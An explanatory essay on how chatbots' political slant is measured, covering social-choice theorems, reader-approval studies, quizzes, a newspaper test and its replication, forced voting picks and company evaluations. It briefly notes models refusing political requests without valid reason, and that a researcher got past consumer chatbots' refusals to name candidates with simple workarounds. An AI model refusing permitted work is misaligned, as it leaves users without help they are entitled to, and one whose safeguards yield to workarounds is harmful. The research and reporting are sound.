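Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting, for example, can fail the third. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank answers about the death penalty as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
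| Abolitionists | Abolish it | Balanced response | Keep it |
| Moderates | Balanced response | Keep it | Abolish it |
| People who dislike evasion | Keep it | Abolish it | Balanced response |

Two of the three groups prefer "abolish it" to the balanced response, two prefer the balanced response to "keep it", and two prefer "keep it" to "abolish it". Whichever answer the developer chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

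Mishra concludes that no single voting rule can align a model while treating all raters equally. He distinguishes this from the more obvious point that a democratic decision always leaves some minority unhappy. But developers can relax one of Arrow's conditions, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions a large literature on the consequences of doing so. The Borda count already gives up the second condition, so adding or removing one answer can change how two others rank. Majority voting also gives consistent results if all answers lie on one line and everyone prefers whichever of two answers is closer to their own position. The people who dislike evasion break this pattern because they rank the middle answer last.

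The economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for group decisions can always give two people the final say over their own private choices and also respect every unanimous preference. In his example of a private choice, someone who wants pink walls should be allowed to have them even if most of the community would prefer white.

Mishra applies this to a chatbot that could call a political party fascist, deny that it is fascist, or call its agenda complicated. The rankings in his example do not conflict with Sen's conditions, but a small change makes them conflict. Suppose Anna and Ben would both rather the chatbot call the party fascist than deny it, but Anna likes "complicated" best and Ben likes it least. If Anna decides between "fascist" and "complicated", "complicated" wins. If Ben decides between "complicated" and "not fascist", "not fascist" wins. But both prefer "fascist" to "not fascist",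 so every answer loses to another.

The conflict arises only if Anna and Ben each have a right to decide part of the answer. Such a right makes sense for the colour of someone's own walls, but is harder to justify for a default response that everyone receives. Sen's theorem also shows only that some combinations of preferences conflict, so it doesn't support Mishra's broader claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

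Together, the theorems show that no method can combine every possible set of preferences without some drawback, such as neglecting a minority or ignoring how strongly people feel. They don't establish whether people will think a particular answer is fair, because a vote between two answers only shows which one a person prefers. A supporter of the death penalty may prefer an essay in favour of it and still consider a balanced response fair. In the 55–45 example, the vote doesn't show how many of the losing 45% would call the winning answer biased, and some of the 55% might call it biased too.

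## What do people on opposing sides say when they judge the same answers?

Two American research teams each showed the same chatbot answers to people who disagree about politics and recorded how each side judged them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured perceived slant by asking which party an answer favoured. Stray and colleagues asked whether readers approved of an answer. The results can differ, because readers on both sides may think a refusal to answer favours neither party and still disapprove of it.

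### Twenty-four models, two answers at a time

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall released their first results in May 2025. They asked 24 models 30 political questions, most of which named both options. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, gives two examples: whether the United States should enact additional tariffs or not, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is. Other questions covered police funding, school vouchers, gun control, and whether Europe and Russia are allies. The researchers also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot and, Harrison reports, added some of the suggestions to the study.

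Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which people compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

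Readers could choose "both" or "neither" as well as one of the two answers, so the researchers could estimate how often readers thought a model's answers were slanted. A choice between the two answers alone would only have ranked the models, since the less biased answer may still be biased.

In total, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each. The researchers averaged them into a score for each model, on which zero means no slant and a negative number means a slant towards Democrats. Fox Business gives the results for two models that were new at the time:

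| Model | Average slant | Topics with a left slant | Topics with no slant | Topics with a right slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

These averages measure the balance between judgements of left and right slant, not the share of readers who were dissatisfied. If each judgement counts as −1, 0 or 1, a score of −0.17 means that judgements of a left slant outnumbered those of a right slant by 17 in every 100. The split could have been 17 to 0, with 83 readers seeing no slant, or 50 to 33, with 17 seeing none.

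According to Harrison, when the models were grouped by company, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second. Google's and DeepSeek's averages were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Grimmer told Fox that every model came out at least slightly left of zero, which is compatible with these results because a neutral model's estimate can fall slightly left of zero by chance.

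### A slant that both parties saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The parties disagreed mainly about how strong the slant was, and Republicans thought it was stronger.

The hostile media effect can explain this gap in strength, but it doesn't explain why Democrats saw a slant in their own favour. If the effect were the only cause, Democrats should have reported a right slant about as much as Republicans reported a left one. In an invented example, Republicans give a model an average score of −0.25 and Democrats give it −0.09. The midpoint is −0.17, and each party's score is 0.08 away from it. With the same disagreement but no shared perception of a slant, the scores would be −0.08 and +0.08.

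Readers' own politics can hardly explain the fourfold difference in perceived slant between OpenAI's answers and Google's, because the researchers drew both sets of readers from the same group of people and hid the names. Something in the answers must have differed too.

Hall nevertheless writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that political bias is "in the eye of the beholder", because contested questions of value have no correct answer to measure it against. He adds that the parties agree more than one might expect. Both statements can be true. When Democrats and Republicans see the same slant in an answer, a developer can't dismiss one party's complaints as mere partisanship. But their agreement doesn't prove that the answer is mistaken or that their shared zero point is the right standard of neutrality, since they may simply share a convention about which policies belong to which party.

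This also affects how often a company has to please one side at the other's expense. In the invented example, suppose that changing the answers moves both parties' scores right by the same amount. A shift of 0.09 brings the Democrats to zero and the Republicans to −0.16, so both groups perceive less slant. Democrats begin to see a slant against them only beyond that point. A shift of 0.17 leaves each party seeing a slant of 0.08 against its own side, which is less than a third of what Republicans saw at first. Some disagreement remains, but the company can remove much of the original slant without choosing between the parties.

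### What an instruction to be neutral changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had people judge the new answers. According to Polarization Research Lab, the instruction significantly reduced the perceived left slant, particularly among Republicans, and raised user satisfaction. Harrison reports that readers also trusted the neutral answers more and rated them higher in quality. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

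The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". The researchers attribute the lower perceived slant to this more ambivalent language. If they are right, a developer could improve its ratings partly by changing the tone of its model's answers, even if they still left out one side's best point.

Models' judgements of bias often differ from people's, so a company that tests a neutrality instruction by asking a model to grade the answers may get a different result than if it asked its users. Repeating a survey of 10,000 people for each new version would be expensive. Hall suggested to Harrison that companies could regularly survey small groups of users and train a model to predict wider reactions, though he said models could not yet do this accurately.

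### The same test a few months later

The researchers ran the test again on major models that companies had released by late summer 2025. This time Grok, xAI's chatbot, was the model that readers placed furthest to the left, as Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture*. The result surprised him because Musk has long campaigned against "woke" AI. Every major model except Gemini again had a noticeable left slant. Republicans saw more of it than Democrats and independents did, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the groups. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes the Llama models, on matters unrelated to this research.)

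Participants in the rerun also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party more highly than the other groups did, but both parties and independents gave their highest ratings to unslanted answers. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions rather than a chatbot that repeats their own views.

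That conclusion may be too strong, because readers supplied both ratings. Someone who agrees with an answer may see no slant in it. People may also rate an answer as less slanted when they like it for other reasons, such as clear writing. The neutrality instruction is better evidence that people value neutral answers, because the researchers used it to change the answers. Stray and colleagues ran a still more direct test. They decided in advance which side each answer took, then compared how that side's supporters and opponents rated it.

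### How maximum equal approval works

Stray and colleagues divide people by their position on the question at hand, rather than by party. For a given question, let s₁(y) be the approval that answer y receives from one side and s₂(y) the approval it receives from the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. In symbols, y is on the frontier P if there is no answer z for which

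s₁(z) ≥ s₁(y) and s₂(z) ≥ s₂(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The definition needs both the frontier and the gap. An answer that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral if the definition used only the gap. If it used only the frontier, an answer that one side loved and the other hated could qualify, because it may be impossible to please the first side further.

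If small changes of wording can shift approval by small amounts, and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, the frontier contains exactly one point where approval is equal. There can't be two, because one would have higher approval from both sides, so the other wouldn't be on the frontier. Researchers can test only a few answers, so they choose the one that comes closest to equal approval. Stray and colleagues also tried measuring the gap as a ratio, and choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side, and the results hardly changed.

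Stray and colleagues argue for this standard by comparing AI systems to mediators. Neutrality is useful in mediation because both sides trust the mediator, and they want some AI systems to play a similar role as shared sources of information. They reject the idea that a neutral system should never change anyone's mind, because it would then have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. They also expect each side to act as a check on the other. Supporters of a policy should object to a weak version of their own case, and opponents should object to misleading arguments in its favour. They leave open whether this would make answers more accurate, as a question for later research.

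One objection is that equal treatment of unequal groups preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues answer that smaller groups often have less power, and that their standard gives a minority's approval the same weight as a majority's. They add that people often disagree about which side has more power. Someone who thinks a larger group deserves more weight will find equal approval too generous to the minority. The method allows a different target for the gap to reflect that view, but it can't determine which target is fair.

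### Eight answers to each question

The study, published in May 2026, introduced a dataset called PARETO, which covers 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and student debt. For each issue, Stray and colleagues collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit, and lightly edited them. Some were neutral, such as whether the AI agreed with the death penalty, and others were politically charged, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had started with questions that did not lean either way, so PARETO adds evidence about the loaded questions that people also ask.

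Each of the 200 questions received eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five were default responses, one each from Meta's Llama Maverick, xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced response. For the balanced response, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the two one-sided answers and had it shorten them to paragraphs of equal length. The response briefly addressed the question at the start and described the trade-offs at the end, without choosing a side. Each side's argument came first in half of the balanced responses, so order could not favour either side overall.

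The 7,434 participants each received four of the 20 issues at random. On each issue, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing where it came from, and said how far they agreed with seven statements about it. This produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", with ratings converted to a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". A score of 0.68 therefore lies between "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5 and "agree" at 0.75, and does not mean that 68% of participants approved.

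To average across issues, Stray and colleagues labelled one side of each issue conservative and the other liberal, so a Democrat who favours the death penalty is on the conservative side of that issue. Most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, so dividing them by party would have put many people on the wrong side.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on the frontier (of 20) | Issues with maximum equal approval (of 20) |
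|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

The averages in the two approval columns can serve as a worked example. Grok's default response has a gap of only 0.01, but the balanced response scores higher with both sides, so Grok's is not on the frontier. Claude's default response rules out Gemini's, which scores lower with both sides, and Llama's, which scores lower with conservatives and no higher with liberals. Five answers remain, with these gaps:

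- Balanced response: |0.68 − 0.69| = 0.01
- Claude, default: |0.64 − 0.70| = 0.06
- GPT, default: |0.60 − 0.72| = 0.12
- Conservative argument: |0.74 − 0.48| = 0.26
- Liberal argument: |0.47 − 0.75| = 0.28

The balanced response has the smallest gap, so it has maximum equal approval among the eight. When Stray and colleagues repeated the calculation for each issue, it won on 12 of the 20. Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee this result, because one side might have trusted AI less in general or thought that GPT had chosen poor arguments for its position.

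An untested answer might still do better with both sides. The eight answers also differ in more than political content. For example, GPT wrote all the balanced responses, so the comparison with Grok's default response partly reflects the quality of GPT's writing.

On average, liberals approved of each model's default responses clearly more than conservatives did, except for Grok's, which the two groups approved of about equally. This broadly agrees with the earlier finding of a left slant, although PARETO measured approval and used newer models. Grok's results still varied by issue. Its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the models' default responses were more popular with conservatives.

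In late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning model. Less than a year later, its average approval was almost equal on both sides. xAI may have changed Grok's politics in between, but the two studies can't establish this because they used different versions of Grok, different questions and different measures.

### What balance costs

People approved most of answers that argued for their own side, which scored 0.74 among conservatives and 0.75 among liberals. Compared with those scores, each group rated balanced answers 0.06 points lower, a drop of about 8%, and answers that argued for the other side 0.27 points lower. A company that replaced a partisan answer with a balanced one would therefore lose a little approval on one side and gain much more on the other.

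This seems to contradict Hall's finding that all groups rate unslanted answers highest, but many people probably don't regard an answer that agrees with them as slanted. Readers in the study by Stray and colleagues found an answer that GPT had written to argue only for their own side about as fair as one that gave both sides equal space. Average agreement that the answer was fair was no more than 2% lower for the balanced one. Some of the answers that participants in Hall's study called unslanted probably also agreed with their politics.

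The drop in approval also varied by issue. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response on abortion than for the argument on their own side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving police funds to social services. Every balanced response gave the two sides equal room, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to participants disapproving of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced response on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." In the tolerance model, no balanced response can satisfy readers who object to any mention of the other side.

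Even on the hardest issues, though, at least one of the eight answers scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. The participant who commented on vouchers rejected the idea of two sides, but opponents of vouchers were, on average, fairly satisfied with an answer that supporters also liked.

### How many people were left dissatisfied

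The strong version of the claim, that some large group will always think a system is slanted against it, depends on the number of dissatisfied people as well as on the average score. A score of 0.68 could come from a crowd of mildly satisfied readers or from a mixture of enthusiasts and furious opponents. Stray and colleagues give some help here, because they counted cases in which a participant's average over all seven statements was very high or very low:

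| Type of answer | Liked (average of 0.75 or more) | Disliked (average of 0.25 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 42% | 4% |
| Default | 37% | 7% |
| One-sided | 34% | 14% |

Readers clearly disliked a balanced response in only 4% of readings. This is strong evidence against the idea that half the country must reject whatever a chatbot writes about politics. It is weaker evidence that people were happy with the responses, because more than half of the readings fell between the two thresholds. These figures also combine both sides and all 20 issues, so the share of abortion opponents who disliked the balanced response about abortion could be well above 4%.

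Participants explained their ratings in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to sort the comments. Among people who liked a balanced response, 66% praised its even-handed presentation and 40% its impartiality, even where it disagreed with them. Among the few who disliked one, 45% called it one-sided or unbalanced, although the two sides had paragraphs of equal length. The opposite complaint, that the answer treated both sides as reasonable when they were not, appeared in 10% of the negative comments on balanced responses and 6% of those on default responses. If a developer gave one side more space to address this complaint, more people would probably call the answers one-sided.

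Balanced responses also lost some of what people liked about the default ones. Readers who approved of default responses were more likely than those who approved of balanced ones to praise the answer for being clear and concise (82% to 72%). They were also about twice as likely to praise it for taking a reasoned position (20% to 9%). One participant liked Grok's reply on gun control because it answered immediately and didn't sugar-coat the answer.

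Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions also received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral questions on the same issue, and the drop was clearest for default responses. However, participants in PARETO were judging replies to other people's questions. Someone who typed an angry question may care more about whether the chatbot accepts its premise, and may be harder to satisfy than a paid reader.

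Both studies used American participants, and PARETO recruited its sample online through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. Conservatives were harder to find there, so the researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to fill their quota. The sample was mostly female and fairly young. Conservatives who sign up for paid online surveys may be more comfortable with AI than other conservatives, which would make their approval scores higher than those of conservatives generally.

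Each answer got only about 19 readings on average (29,736 readings across 1,600 answers), or nine or ten from each side if the sides were equal in size. Each type of answer on a single issue, such as the balanced response on abortion, got about 186. The averages over all 20 issues are therefore much more reliable than the figures for a single issue, and the data are hardly enough to identify the best answer to a single question.

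Each participant also read one answer of up to about 150 words on an issue and could not reply. A person who uses a chatbot for months may notice a pattern that no single answer reveals, such as which facts it mentions first or which side it corrects more often. Their suspicion can grow as a result, as it did for the two readers in the earlier worked example. Neither study followed the same people over time.

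PARETO covers questions of value and leaves out purely factual disputes, where equal approval could conflict with accuracy. If one side rejects a well-established fact, that side may approve more of an answer that is vague about it than of one that states it. Hall told Harrison that his team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. Even on questions of value, each side's average approval rarely rose above 0.70 for answers that didn't argue its case.

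## Why do tests of the same model disagree about its political lean?

When readers rate a model's political lean, the result depends on who the readers are. Tests with fixed scoring rules remove that source of variation, but their results differ at least as much. In 2026, two tests put many of the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one, 80% of its answers were scored as arguing only for the left; in the other, 16% were. Every test uses a particular reference point and way of asking, and changing either can greatly change the measured lean.

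### Political quizzes

Early studies mostly gave models quizzes written for people. David Rozado reported in 2024 that conversational models often gave left-of-centre answers. According to *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes in wording, or different limits on how a model may reply, could shift its score.

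A quiz also forces the model to pick from fixed answers, whereas users mostly receive free text. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, therefore combined three quizzes with three other methods. He checked whether a model's vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, measured how warmly it wrote about 290 public figures from each side, and had another model classify its policy recommendations as left, centrist or right. The quizzes and the other three methods all showed conversational models leaning left on the whole.

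That agreement is better evidence than any single quiz, but the neutral point of each method is questionable. Rozado concedes that typical Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones, such as "balanced budget". If so, ordinary prose would score as slightly Democratic. He also says a different mixture of methods might have ranked the models differently.

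Sakhawat and colleagues gave three quizzes to 26 models and found that about 96% landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. For seven of the models, they also tried ten wordings of the introduction to the questions. The choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores, and the wording explained very little. However, the quiz statements and permitted answers stayed the same throughout, so the study didn't test whether changing those would shift the scores. A model could also answer a quiz consistently and still behave differently in conversation.

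The results also cast doubt on what the Political Compass measures. Its economic scale correlated closely with those of the other two quizzes (0.92 and 0.91). Its other scale is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but it had a correlation of only 0.03 with another quiz's authority scale, compared with 0.72 with that quiz's scale of cultural progressivism. A model that scores as "libertarian" may therefore mostly have given socially progressive answers. When the same models labelled the political slant of 1,063 news articles, their quiz positions did not significantly predict their errors.

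An arbitrary zero point matters less when researchers only want to detect change, because the error is the same each time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that quiz results for seven chatbots moved little in response to Washington's shifting politics, except for Grok's. But the zero point matters a great deal when calling a model left-wing, and a quiz built around Swedish or Danish parties would have yet another zero point.

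### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Washington Post replaced the quiz with open questions. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models the questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used. In the system prompt, he told the models to limit each answer to 30 words, use ninth-grade language and not write in the first person or "give the essay a title". He then marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

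The reference point was therefore the presence of both sides, in any proportion. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that presented only the left's side:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

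GPT-5.5 argued solely for the right in one answer. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more that were wholly left-leaning. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more space for context. The objection has some merit, because a 30-word answer that covers both sides can give each only about 15 words. Westwood and his colleagues had used the same prompt but asked for longer answers.

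An independent replication tested the objection by removing parts of the Post's method. It produced the following shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | close to the Post's 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

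The word limit explains only part of the change. When the replicator removed the other instructions one at a time, the sentence about the title seemed to matter more than the one about ninth-grade language, although the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may have led the models to write persuasively for one side. Answers without the system prompt are probably closer to a model's default response, but OpenAI and Anthropic add their own instructions in their consumer apps.

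For the last row of the table, the questions changed instead of the instructions. A question stayed in only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post's scoring treated support for conquest as the right-leaning position, although most Republicans would reject it. A model that simply opposed conquest therefore counted as one-sided, while Gemini counted as balanced because it was the only model to offer an argument for it.

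These questions strongly affected the result. The replication's percentages are consistent with five answers to each of 30 questions, 11 of which were excluded under the 30% rule. If so, GPT-5.5 argued only for the left in 36 of 55 answers to the excluded questions and 15 of 95 answers to the others. All 14 of Claude's one-sided answers were to excluded questions.

The 30% rule also uses a reference point, the current opinions of each party's voters. If Republican support for some policy rose from 20% to 35%, a question about it would enter the test, and a model that had always opposed the policy would start to look more biased without having changed. The rule doesn't correct for loaded wording either. In one question, the Post asked whether government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", a description of the choice that many conservatives would reject.

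### The same answers under a stricter rule

Some readers of the replication objected to its scoring method, which it had adopted from the Post. A model could present both sides every time, recommend the left-wing policy every time, and still count as balanced. The replicator had partly anticipated this objection by having two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers under stricter rules.

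Under the first rule, an answer was skewed if it favored one side's arguments or did not seriously consider the other side's. Of the same GPT-5.5 answers, 72.6% favored the left at least somewhat, and 21.1% gave no substantial account of the right's case. Of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, 29.5% favored the left, but all of them treated right-leaning views seriously.

The second rule was to place each answer as a whole on a political scale, taking into account its evidence, framing and final recommendation. Under this rule, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were rated at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% of all its answers were rated solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% were rated even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

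GPT-5.5's rate of bias on these 19 questions is thus 16% if bias means leaving out the right's arguments, or 73% if it means preferring the left's. The comparison between the two models is much more consistent. GPT-5.5 leaned further left than Claude under every prompt, set of questions and scoring rule, though the size of the difference varied. A test can therefore be useful for comparing models even if nobody accepts its definition of neutral.

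Other readers thought both methods tested the wrong behaviour. A model might present both sides of a policy fairly when asked, but be less likely to accept evidence for a conclusion the right favours. To detect this, a researcher would have to give the model equally strong arguments for left-wing and right-wing conclusions and compare how far it accepted them. Neither the Post nor the replication did this.

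### Forced to name a candidate

The Post's format left at least a little room for balance, but a test in October 2026 left none. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

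A forced choice shows which option a model prefers but not how strongly. A model that preferred the Democrat in every race could score 100% whether its preference was slight or strong. The instruction also ruled out declining to answer, which many people would consider the neutral response.

A neutral model might have split its picks evenly between the parties or agreed with local voters, and neither is obviously the right standard. Both models did badly by either standard. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

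OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "objective by default" and that the study had tested a developer interface with a prompt that required a recommendation. The consumer versions of both chatbots did refuse to choose, although Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple workarounds. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user sees, and better evidence of what a developer might get from these models in a voting-advice app.

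Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with internet search turned off. Given the candidates' names, GPT-6.1 Sol still picked the Democrat in 24 races, picked the Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from its training, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and read. With search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

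Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers had not written and could not see. Parikh suspected hidden instructions, but nobody outside the company knows what this text contained. The no-search test was also small, and because Grok refused so often, the test shows more clearly that a Republican lean disappeared than that a Democratic one was present.

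The sources a model reads can also depend on the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about that year's Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the New York Times. Convovo demanded a single name, which may have led Grok to look for recommendations. Partisan voter guides supply these, but newspapers mostly don't.

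An earlier study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, also found that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The study found that 90% of answers about elections failed, but this counts any answer that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so it is not a rate of political bias. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

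### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests that avoid quizzes and forced choices. In October 2025, OpenAI released an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

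- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side of a question that has several legitimate sides, when the user hasn't asked for only one.
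- **Political refusal:** declining a political request without a valid reason.

The combined score runs from 0, for no bias, to 1. It is based on the standard of objectivity in OpenAI's published rules for its models, which is so strict that even the company's own reference answers do not score zero. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

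This score measures how much bias the grader found, not its direction. A model that amplified liberal and conservative users' views equally would score badly, but a test of average lean might place it in the centre. Readers who find GPT-5.5 left-leaning could not tell from this score whether OpenAI agrees with them.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is hard to compare with the Post's 80% because it covers responses on every subject, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out web search, which strongly influenced Grok's choices in the Convovo study.

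Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as its reference point. The company sends a model pairs of opposing requests on the same topic, and a grader checks whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic says such prompts can change the result appreciably, so part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may reflect the instructions.

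*AI's Political Architecture* reports that ordinary readers judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models, only a few months before Grok 4 scored 96%. Both findings could be right even about the same version of Grok. A model may write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, yet favour the tax when asked whether it is a good idea. Paired prompts mainly test the first kind of request, while the readers judged answers to the second.

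The method also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%) or Llama 4 (31%). A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never did.

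More recent percentages from Anthropic measure something different from these scores, though they can look like updates. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8% in a test of whether they help with legitimate election requests and decline harmful ones. In simulated attempts to run covert influence campaigns, they scored 94% and 90%. A model could pass both tests and still lean towards one party. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 accordingly lists political even-handedness and election integrity as separate evaluations.

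### Models that grade models

One objection to both companies' tests is that each company graded with its own model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself and its competitors, and GPT-5 graded OpenAI's models. If a grader shares the political assumptions of the model it is grading, it may not detect them.

Anthropic answers that other graders gave similar results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also scored Gemini and Grok slightly above itself, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

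Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. Two models trained on much the same text could miss the same bias, and human graders may agree less often because their politics differ. If half of the human graders are conservatives who notice loaded terms that the others overlook, their disagreement is evidence of how the public would react, which a more uniform group of graders would not provide.

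The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, whose answers were the hardest to judge. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them politely said that the issue was complex and never did what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on the weight a grader gives to substance as well as tone, and a user who received the evasive answer would probably agree with Claude.

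Models and people agree closely on simpler judgements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched the Post reporter's labels in 98% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 in the replication. Those labels only record whether an answer contains an argument from each side. When the replicator compared the two newer models as graders, Claude Fable 5 accepted about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial judgements, and most of the disputes were about answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Agreement between models can't show whether the remaining errors favour one side, but checking a sample against graders of different political views would.

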